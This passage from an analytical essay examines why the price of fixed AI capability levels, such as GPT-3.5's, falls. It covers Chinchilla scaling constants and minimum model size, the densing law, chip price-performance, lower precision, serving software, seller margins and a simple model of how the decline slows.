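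The difference affects explanations of past price falls as well as forecasts. If cost is proportional to model size, longer training alone could make Chinchilla's level 24 times cheaper with the printed constants, but only 6.5 times cheaper with the corrected ones. With the unrounded 2022 constants, an 8-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla after training on about 56 trillion tokens, but with the corrected constants no amount of training data would be enough.

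A developer would also stop shrinking the model well before reaching the limit. The next table uses the corrected constants to show how much text a smaller model would need to match Chinchilla. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed | Training computation relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1x |
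| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 1.3x |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 3.3x |
| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 12x |
| 12 billion | about 1,300 trillion | about 160x |
| 10.7 billion | unlimited | unlimited |

Halving the size of the model takes 30% more training computation. Reducing it from 15 billion to 12 billion parameters would save a fifth of the cost of running it, but would take about 14 times as much training computation.

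Longer training can shrink the model needed for some levels more than for others. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter. Under the corrected constants, a model would need at least about 6 billion parameters to match its loss, 29 times fewer than GPT-3 has. The figure is rough because OpenAI used different text and the formula is least reliable for models with little data. Still, it suggests that some of the early fall in the price of GPT-3's level came from correcting the mistake of training large models on too little text, which developers no longer make. Longer training saves less when the flagship that set the level had already trained on plenty of text.

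The form of the formula is also uncertain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version in which the effects of size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, this version had less than half the error of the standard formula when predicting the results of training on more data. Calculating N_min is an extreme case of such a prediction, since it assumes unlimited data. The more general formula that Busbridge and colleagues use, which raises the sum of the size and data terms to a power, still implies a minimum size, but a different one.

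### Better methods move the limit

Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, barely a third of the corrected limit for Chinchilla's level, but it scored slightly higher than Chinchilla on MMLU. Longer training can't explain this, whichever constants are right. Even with the printed 2022 constants, a model of that size would need roughly 1,800 trillion tokens to match Chinchilla, but Phi-3-mini was trained on 3.3 trillion.

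This does not contradict the formula, because its constants describe one training method and one kind of text. N_min depends on *A* raised to the power 1/α, or about 2.9, so a method that reduced *A* by a fifth would reduce the size of the smallest possible model by nearly half. Better data can also raise a model's benchmark score by more than its loss on ordinary web text would predict, for example if the data resemble textbooks and the benchmark resembles an exam.

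The smallest sufficient model for a level, meaning the smallest that can reach it with the methods of the time, has therefore shrunk. Chinchilla scored above 60% on MMLU in March 2022 with 70 billion parameters, and Phi-3-mini did so in April 2024 with 3.8 billion. That is an 18-fold reduction in 25 months, or about 4x a year. Jones gives figures from Stanford HAI's AI Index that imply a 142-fold reduction in two years, but they leave out Chinchilla and so start too high, with a 540-billion-parameter model in 2022.

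*Small models, big threats* (2026) also found that, among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed for a given average score fell over time. It warns that many people suspect developers of tuning models to such benchmarks, which would make the fall look larger than it is.

### How fast the limit moves

The best-known estimate, from *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), is much higher than 4x a year. The paper defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a reference model, trained on one trillion tokens, would need to get the same score. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

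The researchers tested 29 open models on five benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. The highest density of any model to date doubled about every 3.3 months. At that rate, the model needed for a fixed level would become about 12 times smaller each year. In one of their examples, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 matched or beat Mistral 7B, released four months earlier.

Density growth is a poor measure of how fast the smallest sufficient model shrinks, because density also rises when models are trained for longer. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a 23-billion-parameter reference model trained on one trillion. Its density would therefore be 2.9 even if nobody had improved the data or methods. This effect has no upper limit, because a model trained on enough data can reach a loss that no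 reference model, however large, could reach with one trillion tokens. Measured density rose partly because developers trained models for longer, which soon brings diminishing returns.

The record of the GPT-3.5 level does not support such a fast rate after early 2024 either. If the smallest model that reaches this level had kept halving in size every 3.3 months after Phi-3-mini, a model with about 57 million parameters would have been enough by the end of 2025. Xiao and colleagues trained reference models with 5 million to 830 million parameters, and most scored no better than guessing. LFM2-2.6B, a 2025 model more than 40 times the projected size, fell just short of GPT-3.5's score.

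Prices also suggest that models are shrinking more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving a given score with open-weight models fell 4.6x to 4.7x a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. If models had become 12 times smaller each year and hosts had passed on the savings, costs should have fallen faster than that. The two rates need not match, because the benchmarks differ and some newer models use more tokens. Xiao and colleagues attribute a 267-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level models to rising density, but market prices also reflect lower markups and cheaper computation.

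In the same study, pruning (removing parts of a trained model) and distillation usually produced models with a lower density than the originals. A distilled model can be cheaper than its teacher but less capable for its size than a good model trained from scratch.

Another approach is to hold training computation constant. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results from about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores that developers typically reached with a given amount of training computation. On four of six benchmarks, these limits still held for newer models when fitted to older ones, but in mathematical reasoning the limit kept rising.

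Where the limit holds steady, a developer who halves a model's size has to train it on at least twice as many tokens to keep the same score. This suggests that much of the shrinkage on those benchmarks came from longer training. Longer training can't explain all of it, since Phi-3-mini used about an eighth of Chinchilla's training computation, not counting the computation other models used to write part of Phi-3-mini's training text.

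### Whether small models gain less from better methods

If new methods helped large models more than small ones, the smallest model that could reach an old level of capability would shrink more slowly as it got smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern of this kind. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it then needed. The improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient in total, or less than 100 times when combined with others from the literature.

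Most of the remaining gain appeared only with more computation. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at reaching a modest loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. The researchers could account for a total gain of 3,360x by extending these trends to a typical 2023 training budget.

In this study, "small" means trained with little computation. Its test models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and were trained only briefly. Phi-3-mini has few parameters by today's standards, but its training took about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, nearly six times the budget that the study uses for 2023. The distinction matters for the price of old levels because a model with few parameters can, with very long training, benefit from methods that work best at scale. The study also includes no experiments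 on data, to which Microsoft attributed all of Phi-3-mini's advantage.

The pattern may also reflect what developers chose to work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods suited to large training runs because they were making their runs larger. With a fixed supply of computation, they might have found more methods that help small runs. So the experiments are weak evidence that small models will soon stop improving, but they do suggest that a rate measured on the largest training runs won't apply to small ones.

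### Facts need space

Some abilities may be harder to fit into a small model than others. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, distinguishes skills such as reasoning, which better training can pack into fewer parameters, from facts that a model can't work out and has to store. For example, storing a university's founding year takes about 9 bits even if the model can narrow it down to about 500 possibilities. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

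Li wrote 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity and tested open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on them. Size explained 91% of the variation in their scores. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.0013 a month, indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law predicts 0.0129.

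This result and the densing law concern different abilities, though Li presents the result as a refutation of the law. A model can get better at mathematics without storing more obscure facts. Li's summary of the law, that a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023, also implies a much slower rate than the law does. A tenfold reduction in three years means halving about every 11 months. Halving every 3.5 months, the rate Li quotes, would reduce the parameter count more than 1,000-fold over the same period.

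It is unclear how much this limits the GPT-3.5 level. The knowledge MMLU tests is mostly the kind that appears in many textbooks, which even small models tend to learn. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could in principle store over 200 million facts of 9 bits each if it stored nothing else. But training a model to store only the facts on a test would make the test meaningless. A smaller model has to leave out more knowledge of every kind, including some that the test covers.

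Li found that the total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model predicted its factual knowledge better than the number active for each token. Such models can therefore use less computation per token without losing as many facts as a dense model of the same active size, but they still need the memory to hold those facts.

### Small models as agents

In Epoch AI's essay on inference costs, Jean-Stanislas Denain proposed a minimum size for models used as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. He added that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, meaning that they fail more easily when a task differs from their training. He gave no figure for the minimum size and no measurements for either claim.

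Both are plausible. An agent must handle situations that its training did not cover, so broad knowledge is more useful to it than to a model that answers exam questions. Busbridge and colleagues' finding that a student model can fail to keep up with a strong teacher model also fits, although they measured prediction errors rather than the ability to act.

Results from 2026 show that cheap models can do more than this view might suggest. In March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its range. Epoch AI scores it at 146.5 on its index of overall capability, and scores Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship from June 2025, at 146.2. The margins of error are several points wide, but the small model roughly matched the flagship nine months later. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that budget models matched the flagship of one quarter earlier on most tests of agentic and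 professional work.

These results do not disprove Denain's claim, because OpenAI does not publish the size of its cheap models. GPT-5.4 nano could have many times more parameters than Phi-3-mini, with only a fraction of them active. Open-weight models that fit on a consumer graphics card provide better evidence because their sizes are known. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best of these trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU. This comparison excludes very large models but provides little evidence about those under 5 billion parameters. Three of its measures are question-and-answer benchmarks or ratings of chatbot answers, which would not reveal brittleness in long tasks.

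On MMLU, the best model under 5 billion parameters in Liquid AI's comparison, Qwen3 4B, scores well above GPT-3.5 but well below GPT-4. If agents need a minimum model size, this would matter most for the levels that new flagship models set on agentic tests. Models that reach those levels might have to stay fairly large, which would limit how far smaller models could lower the price. It would matter little for the GPT-3.5 level, which requires only multiple-choice answers.

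### Has shrinkage run out for the GPT-3.5 level?

Developers have not reached a known minimum size. Phi-3-mini passed the level with 3.8 billion parameters in 2024, and LFM2-2.6B missed it by 0.4 points the following year. LFM2-8B-A1B just reached it with 1.5 billion active parameters. Progress seems to have slowed, though. Model size fell 18-fold from Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, but only 1.5-fold from Phi-3-mini to LFM2-2.6B, or 2.5-fold to LFM2-8B-A1B's active size.

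The price has tracked the decline in model size even less closely. Llama 3.1 8B, which still sets the level's lasting price, has twice as many parameters as Phi-3-mini or Qwen3 4B.

DeepInfra's prices suggest why. It charges $0.025 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and $0.020 for Llama 3.2 3B, which has 60% fewer parameters but costs only 20% less. A straight line through these two points gives

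price = $0.0167 + $0.00104 × billions of parameters.

On that line, about two-thirds of the price of Llama 3.1 8B does not depend on its size. Replacing it with an equally good 4-billion-parameter model would lower the price to about $0.021. Even a model with no parameters would cost $0.017, so using smaller models could lower the price of this level by at most a factor of 1.5.

Two rounded prices from one host can't establish the real cost of running a small model, and the line is not a hard limit. LFM2-8B-A1B needs less than a fifth as much computation per token as Llama 3.1 8B, and it briefly sold for half of what DeepInfra later charged for the Llama model. Smaller models could therefore still lower the price of the GPT-3.5 level, perhaps by another factor of two, if a host finds it worthwhile to keep one on sale.

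## How fast does the price fall when the model no longer shrinks?

Hosts have sold two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, unchanged since 2024, and their prices have fallen by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9 each year. That is slightly faster than the performance of AI chips per dollar has improved (1.49x a year), but far slower than the price of GPT-3.5-level capability fell early on. The estimate is based on a few prices, some of which rose during 2026.

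Better chips can keep lowering the price for as long as each generation improves on the last. Other savings run out, because competition can remove a seller's margin only once, engineers can't store a number in less than one bit, and a one-word answer can't be shortened. Savings from better serving software, the programs that run a model on the chips, last longer than these but not as long as savings from better chips.

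### Competition and margins

How far competition can lower a price depends on the seller's margin. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis of how much text the world's AI chips can produce, assumes that OpenAI earns a gross margin of 50% on its GPT models, while the Chinese company Moonshot sells its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 at close to cost. If so, GPT prices are twice the cost of serving the models, and competition alone could halve those prices.

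A saving of that size doesn't last long. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that competition lowered prices by an additional factor of 1.2 to 2.5 a year. If a seller charges twice its cost, its price would fall to cost in nine months at 2.5x a year, or in almost four years at 1.2x.

The margin on some closed models could be larger. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost 87% less than comparable closed ones, so the closed models cost between seven and eight times as much. If the whole gap were margin, competition could eventually lower prices by that factor. But most buyers still choose the closed models, and the researchers suggest that these may be better in ways the index doesn't measure, or that buyers care about reputation, privacy and support.

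Releasing a model's parameters lets rivals compete but doesn't guarantee that they will. The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, but in late 2025, 137 open-weight models had only one host and 14 had ten or more. Hosts also charged very different prices for the same model. In extreme cases, the standard deviation of the prices was 1.7 times their average. Faster hosts tended to charge more, which explains some of the spread.

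Prices at the GPT-3.5 level probably already reflect most of this saving. At least two hosts charged $0.02 per million input tokens for Llama 3.1 8B in November 2026, and neither could charge much more than the other without losing customers who only want the lowest price.

### Lower precision

A host can store each of a model's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory they take up to a quarter. Epoch AI found that reading the parameters for each new token usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so having less data to read lets the host generate more tokens per second.

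Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each and would take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can in theory read 576 terabytes per second, so reading them all once takes 0.9 milliseconds at 4 bits and would take 3.5 at 16.

The full saving is less than fourfold, because the chips also have to read each user's cache of the conversation so far. In Epoch AI's example, a rack can serve about 870 users at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. With about 8,500 tokens per user, the caches add roughly 240 gigabytes to the data the chips read in each pass.

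| Bits per parameter | Parameters | Caches | Total read per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 240 GB | 2,240 GB |
| 4 | 500 GB | 240 GB | 740 GB |
| 2 | 250 GB | 240 GB | 490 GB |

Rounding the parameters from 16 bits to 4 reduces the total by a factor of 3, but going from 4 to 2 reduces it by only another factor of 1.5 and is much more likely to make the model worse. A host could also compress the caches, but that saving is limited in the same way.

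DeepInfra's "Turbo" version of Llama 3.1 8B probably uses reduced precision. If so, the price of the GPT-3.5 level already reflects some of this saving.

### Shorter outputs

The cost of a task also falls when a model needs fewer tokens to complete it. In Denain's FrontierMath example, from Epoch AI's essay on inference costs, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million eight months later. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, but its total output was still 2.7 times cheaper, a rate of 4.4 times a year.

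The number of tokens can't keep falling like this. Two more reductions of the same size would leave about 68,000 tokens for the whole benchmark, or a little over 200 for each of its roughly 300 problems. That is barely enough for a few lines of working and an answer.

Denain notes that models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning. This could shorten outputs further, but he says it may require larger models, which cost more per token. GPT-5.2's higher price is consistent with this trade-off, although OpenAI doesn't publish the model's size or its profit margin.

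Shorter outputs could save little at the oldest levels, because the models at those levels answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions without reasoning at length. Shorter outputs matter most for levels that reasoning models first reached from late 2024 onwards, so the cost of those levels may fall quickly for a while even if the price per token doesn't.

### How fast chips get cheaper

The hardware rate of 1.49x a year comes from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch divided the combined performance of the chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers spent on them. The rate is the trend fitted to all twelve quarters. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, which alone would give a rate of 1.4x a year.

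Most of the improvement came in 2025. Chips bought that year gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, which gave 23% more than those bought in 2023. Nvidia's Blackwell generation accounts for the jump. At late-2025 prices, its GB300 chip gave 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the older H100.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate was lower, at around 1.3x a year. It used the launch prices of leading data-centre chips and included each chip's share of the cost of its server. The newer estimate covers only the chip and gives more weight to chips that sold well. The choice of estimate matters a great deal for an old level, because over five years computation becomes 3.7 times cheaper at 1.3x a year and 7.3 times cheaper at the newer 1.49x.

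Both figures only approximate how fast a host's costs fall. They use purchase prices, although many hosts rent their chips, and they leave out electricity. The newer series also ends in 2025, so it can't show whether chips kept getting cheaper in 2026.

Epoch AI's measure of chip performance avoids counting the savings from lower precision twice. It multiplies the number of operations a chip can do by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones scores the same at both precisions.

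Chip prices also include a profit margin. Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its suppliers, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. If competition reduced that profit, chips would become cheaper without improving, but this again could happen only once.

### Whether chips improve faster for inference

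A chip's peak performance is an imperfect guide to how many tokens it can produce, because memory and the connections between chips often set the limit. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to account for these limits. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic work by this index, though it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second.

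The gain has to be measured per dollar to be comparable with the hardware rate. Epoch AI's performance and price data imply that a GB300 in the second quarter of 2025 cost about 1.3 times as much as an H100 in the first quarter of 2023, after inflation. The table shows each gain divided by 1.3 and spread over the 2.25 years between those dates.

| Measure | Gain per chip | Gain per dollar | Gain per dollar, per year |
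|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled agentic inference | 25x | 19x | 3.7x |
| Peak performance, adjusted for precision | 3.8x | 2.9x | 1.6x |
| 8-bit operations | 2.5x | 1.9x | 1.3x |
| Memory speed | 2.4x | 1.8x | 1.3x |

For large models doing agentic work, chips may therefore have improved more than twice as fast as the usual hardware rate. The 3.7x figure is probably somewhat too high because it leaves out the cost of the rest of the rack, which affects capacity. A GB300 in a group of 72 connected chips has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of a nearly identical chip in a group of eight.

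A small model such as Llama 3.1 8B gains much less, because it fits on a single chip and doesn't need fast connections to 71 others. If its precision stays the same, its speed depends mainly on the chip's memory speed and arithmetic speed, both of which improved by only about 1.3x a year per dollar. The hardware rate for the oldest levels could therefore be lower than 1.49x.

Guidance from Amazon's cloud division, which Nexithon Technologies cites, also suggests that small models benefit less from the most powerful chips. Relative to the L4, a modest Nvidia chip, the H100 produces 3.5 times as many tokens at 3 times the cost, or 17% more tokens per dollar. The mid-range L40S produces 2.5 times as many as the L4 at 1.7 times the cost, or 47% more per dollar.

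Nvidia's own figures are higher. It claims that a GB300 system produces tokens at up to ten times lower cost than an H200 system in a test that replays coding sessions with very large models. *Nvidia Blackwell Cuts AI Inference Costs 35x Per Token* (Hart, 2026) reports a gain of up to 35-fold over the H100's generation, but also reports up to 4.5 times as many tokens per dollar for the B200, another Blackwell chip. "Up to" figures reflect the most favourable model and speed, so they can't serve as an average rate.

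Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most of the growth in inference capacity came from buying more chips, which does not make a token cheaper. The rest came from getting about 1.8 times as much inference (4.6 divided by 2.6) from each unit of computing power.

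Prices can rise even while capacity grows. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that inference capacity was growing 3.4x a year and the number of tokens processed around 10x. If demand for large models grows that much faster than supply, their tokens will become more expensive even as each new chip produces them more efficiently.

### Better serving software

Hosts can also get more tokens from the same chips through speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a full read of the main model's parameters. Epoch AI estimates that this triples the speed of generating text but raises a host's total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up processing the input. It probably helps a small model like Llama 3.2 3B less, because the draft model can't be much smaller than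 the main one.

A host can also process one group of users' input while generating another group's output. Processing input mostly keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while generating output mostly keeps its memory busy, so doing both at once leaves neither idle.

Once a host uses both techniques, the remaining gain depends on how close its chips run to their theoretical limit. Epoch AI checked its calculations against 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design as Kimi K2.6. The chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. Correcting for this lowered the estimated output of a full GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000, so perfect software would increase output only 1.6x. Smaller installations have more to gain, since the uncorrected calculation overestimated the speed of the test runs fivefold on average.

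New chips often start with much worse software, which makes early gains look dramatic. Hart reports that Nvidia's software reduced the cost of running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on Blackwell from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens within two months. At that rate, the model would become about 27,000 times cheaper to run in a year, so most of the improvement must have come from fixing problems specific to a new product. Engineers can repeat such fixes with each generation of chips, but part of the gain only brings the new chips up to their specified performance.

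Other savings depend on the kind of work. In a test described by Nexithon Technologies, the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran real coding sessions through DeepSeek-V4-Pro for eight hours. Without extra storage, 60% of the input processing was repeated work on text the system had already processed. Saving that text on shared drives raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. This doesn't lower the cost of running MMLU, because its short multiple-choice questions have no earlier session to reuse.

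Serving software therefore keeps saving money only if engineers keep inventing new techniques. It could easily add to the rate at which hardware lowers costs for several more years, but there is no evidence that it can keep cutting the cost of an unchanged small model by a large factor every year.

### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much hardware, algorithmic progress and competition each contributed to the fall in benchmark costs between April 2024 and November 2025. They divided the rate at which costs fell for open-weight models by the rate at which hardware prices fell, and called the result algorithmic progress. Costs fell faster when closed models were included, and they attributed the difference to competition.

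| Source | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Better algorithms | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Competition | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Total | 5.3x | 11.7x |

The split assumes that hosts sell open-weight models at a constant, small margin. This is doubtful because Demirer and colleagues found that most of these models have only one host, although the threat of a new rival may keep a single host's price down. The split also assumes that open-weight and closed models improve at the same technical pace, which is plausible because open-weight models have followed the frontier with a fairly short delay.

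The hardware figure has a small error. Epoch AI earlier estimated that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, a factor of 1.3, but the researchers treated this as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. Correcting the error raises the algorithmic factor to about 3.5. Using Epoch AI's newer hardware rate of 1.49 instead gives 3.1.

The choice of period matters more than the error. The study covers the months when spending shifted to Blackwell chips, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. If hosts' costs fell that fast, the algorithmic factor would be only about 2.4.

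The rate also depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, not just the best-value ones, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2x a year, less than the hardware rate. Taken literally, this would mean that algorithms got worse. The researchers suggest that many developers were trying to improve other things, such as speed. Best-value models are the better guide to the price of a level, but the 3x figure is not a general rate of progress.

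Even if the study's estimate of algorithmic progress is right, most of that progress may not lower the price of a capability level whose model has stopped shrinking. The study's definition includes better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, all of which involve a new model. It also includes serving software, which can make an existing model cheaper, but the study can't separate those savings from the ones that involve a new model.

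To support their estimate, Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of energy efficiency by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after allowing for better hardware. That is the total gain over two years, so it comes to about 1.8x a year, well below 3x.

### The price of an unchanged model

The same-model price removes the effect of new models directly. What remains is the combined effect of chips, serving software, precision and margins.

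Closed models are of little use for measuring this, because their sellers seldom change prices. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a closed model changed in 1.8% of weeks, or about once a year, and in 0.9% of weeks when weighted by use. OpenAI still charges a blended $0.75 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 times the price of the GPT-3.5 level. The model's costs have surely fallen since 2023, but its price doesn't show by how much.

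Open-weight models change price in 5.5% of weeks, or 10.5% when weighted by use, and their prices drift down on average. The researchers charted these changes but did not estimate an annual rate. The recorded prices of three small models allow a rough estimate of that rate.

| Model | Earlier price | Later price | Change | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10, Jul 2024 | $0.025, Nov 2026 | 4x cheaper | 1.8x |
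| Llama 3.2 3B | $0.08, Sep 2024 | $0.020, Nov 2026 | 4x cheaper | 1.9x |
| Llama 3.2 3B | $0.06, Nov 2024 | $0.020, Nov 2026 | 3x cheaper | 1.7x |
| Mistral NeMo | $0.025, Feb 2026 | $0.029, Oct 2026 | 16% dearer | – |

The rates of 1.8x and 1.9x are probably slightly too high, since they again compare a median price with a low one. The 1.7x rate, which starts from Appenzeller's price, is fairer. All three are above 1.49x, and software, precision and thinner margins could together account for the difference, a modest factor of about 1.2x a year.

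The price of Llama 3.1 8B fell from $0.10 in July 2024 to $0.0275 in February 2026, or 2.3x a year, and then to $0.025 by November, or 1.1x a year. These prices come from different sources, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the timing fits the chip data. The price fell quickly while performance per dollar was roughly doubling each year, and it nearly stopped falling in 2026, when chip rents rose.

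If the cost of a fixed score among open-weight models falls 4.6x a year, and the price of an unchanged model falls 1.8x a year, then new models contribute roughly the remaining factor of 2.6. This is only an approximation, because the two rates come from different models and periods. It suggests that when new models stop lowering the price of a capability level, that price falls less than half as fast, measured on a logarithmic scale.

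Zhu found that the list prices of existing models fell by about 7% a year, which is slower still. At that rate, a price would take more than nine years to halve. The figure is weak evidence about costs, because the sample includes closed models, but it is more realistic for a buyer who can't switch models.

### Why an old level can fall more slowly than hardware, or rise

Old models can become more expensive to serve as they lose users. Each time a chip reads a model's parameters, it can generate a token for many users at once, so the cost per token falls as more users share each read. Nexithon Technologies cites tests by the industry group MLCommons of Nvidia's newest chips, called Vera Rubin. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, a rack of these chips produced about 48,900 tokens per second. With five requests, a system of the same class produced about 800. If both cost the same to run, each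 token costs about 61 times as much with five requests.

A small model can run on one chip instead of a whole rack, but its host still has to spread the chip's cost over fewer tokens when customers move to newer models. The host can raise the price, accept a loss or withdraw the model, as some low-cost hosts in Gundlach and colleagues' data did.

When a single host withdraws a model, the price increase can cancel many months of savings from cheaper hardware. If the cheapest host charges $0.02 and the next cheapest charges $0.04, the price doubles when the cheapest withdraws, which cancels about 21 months of progress at the hardware rate. Something close to this happened to the GPT-3.5 level in 2026, when the LFM2-8B-A1B offer lapsed and the price doubled. A withdrawal is less likely to raise the price of a model with many hosts, but few open-weight models have many.

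Small models also benefit less from faster chips because part of the time each generation step takes doesn't depend on the model's size. Epoch AI's analysis includes a delay of about 5 milliseconds per step for scheduling and communication between chips. At 8 bits per parameter, a chip that reads 8 terabytes per second needs only 1 millisecond to read all of Llama 3.1 8B. With the full delay, each step would take 6 milliseconds, and a chip with twice the memory speed would cut that by 8%, to 5.5 milliseconds.

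The delay for a small model should be much shorter than Epoch AI's estimate, which is based on a trillion-parameter model spread over several chips. But even with a delay of 1 millisecond, doubling the memory speed would shorten the step by only a quarter. DeepInfra's prices show a similar pattern, since about two-thirds of the price of Llama 3.1 8B appears not to depend on the model's size. Hosts can spread the fixed part over more users at once, but only if enough people still want the model.

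The price of computation depends on demand for chips as well as on their quality. When chips are plentiful, a better new chip lowers the rent on older ones, because nobody will pay more per token to use an H100 than a GB300. Even a host that never buys new hardware then benefits from the improvement. When chips are scarce, owners of old ones can keep their rents high or raise them, as Phillips reported they did in 2026.

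A rise in chip rents offsets hardware progress quickly. If chips improve by 1.49x a year, a 20% increase in rent for the same performance cancels between five and six months of improvement, and a 49% increase cancels a full year. The increase affects old levels even if the shortage comes entirely from demand for the newest models, because a host can use the same chips for either. A host will keep selling Llama 3.1 8B for $0.025 only if it can't earn more by running a larger model on those chips.

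## What happens to forecasts that extend recent rates?

A forecast that extends a level's early rate of price decline for several more years can be wrong by a factor of hundreds. Extending the GPT-3.5 level's average rate from October 2024 would have given a price of $0.0001 per million tokens in November 2026, about 240 times too low. The forecast can also be far too high, because some levels stay expensive for a year and then suddenly become cheap. The slowdown matters least to buyers who keep moving to newer levels, since each new level starts at a high price that later falls fast.

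### A simple model of the slowdown

If the price of a token is proportional to the size of the model, the price of a level at age *t* is

P(t) = h(t) × [N_min + (N₀ − N_min)e^(−kt)].

Here h(t) is the price per parameter, which falls at the hardware rate of 1.49x a year. The term in brackets is the size of the model. It starts at N₀, the size of the first model to reach the level, and shrinks towards N_min, the size of the smallest model that can reach it. A larger *k* makes it shrink faster.

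On a logarithmic scale, the price falls at a rate of

g + k × (N − N_min) / N,

where g = ln 1.49 = 0.40 and N is the current size. The fraction is the share of the current model that developers can still remove. It is close to 1 at first, so the rate starts near g + k, the sum of both effects. It approaches zero as N approaches N_min, which leaves only g.

Suppose the first model is 50 times the minimum size, similar to the 55-fold shrinkage at the GPT-3 level. With k = 1.94, the price initially falls 10x a year. Cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 1.49 and smaller models a factor of 6.7. The table compares this case with a constant decline of 10x a year and with a case in which better training methods halve N_min every year.

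| Age | Constant 10x | Fixed N_min | Fall over the year | N_min halves yearly | Fall over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | $20 | $20 | – | $20 | – |
| 1 year | $2 | $2.15 | 9.3x | $2.02 | 9.9x |
| 2 years | $0.20 | $0.36 | 6.0x | $0.23 | 8.9x |
| 3 years | $0.02 | $0.14 | 2.6x | $0.033 | 7.0x |
| 4 years | $0.002 | $0.083 | 1.7x | $0.0067 | 4.8x |
| 5 years | $0.0002 | $0.055 | 1.5x | $0.0019 | 3.6x |

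The slowdown comes later if N_min keeps falling. If N_min halves every year, the price still falls 3.6x in the fifth year, and the rate then settles at about 3x a year (2 × 1.49). It drops to the hardware rate of 1.49x a year only when N_min stops falling.

After one year, the three prices differ by less than 8%. Real prices often drop by half or more in a single step, so a forecaster with one year of data could not tell which case applied. By the fifth year, the price with a fixed N_min is about 270 times the price at a constant 10x.

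The model leaves out some things that affect real prices. For example, most of what DeepInfra charges for a small model doesn't depend on its size, so halving the size of a 4-billion-parameter model would lower its price by only a tenth. Price declines at such a host would slow sooner than parameter counts suggest.

The model also leaves out markups, which can grow as well as shrink. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported that competition had pushed AI companies to price aggressively, yet Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024 to about 40% in 2025. The ratio of the company's costs to its revenue therefore fell about 3.2-fold, from 1.94 to about 0.6. A forecaster who extended Anthropic's price trend from that period would have missed much of the fall in its costs.

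### A task that costs $50,000 at first

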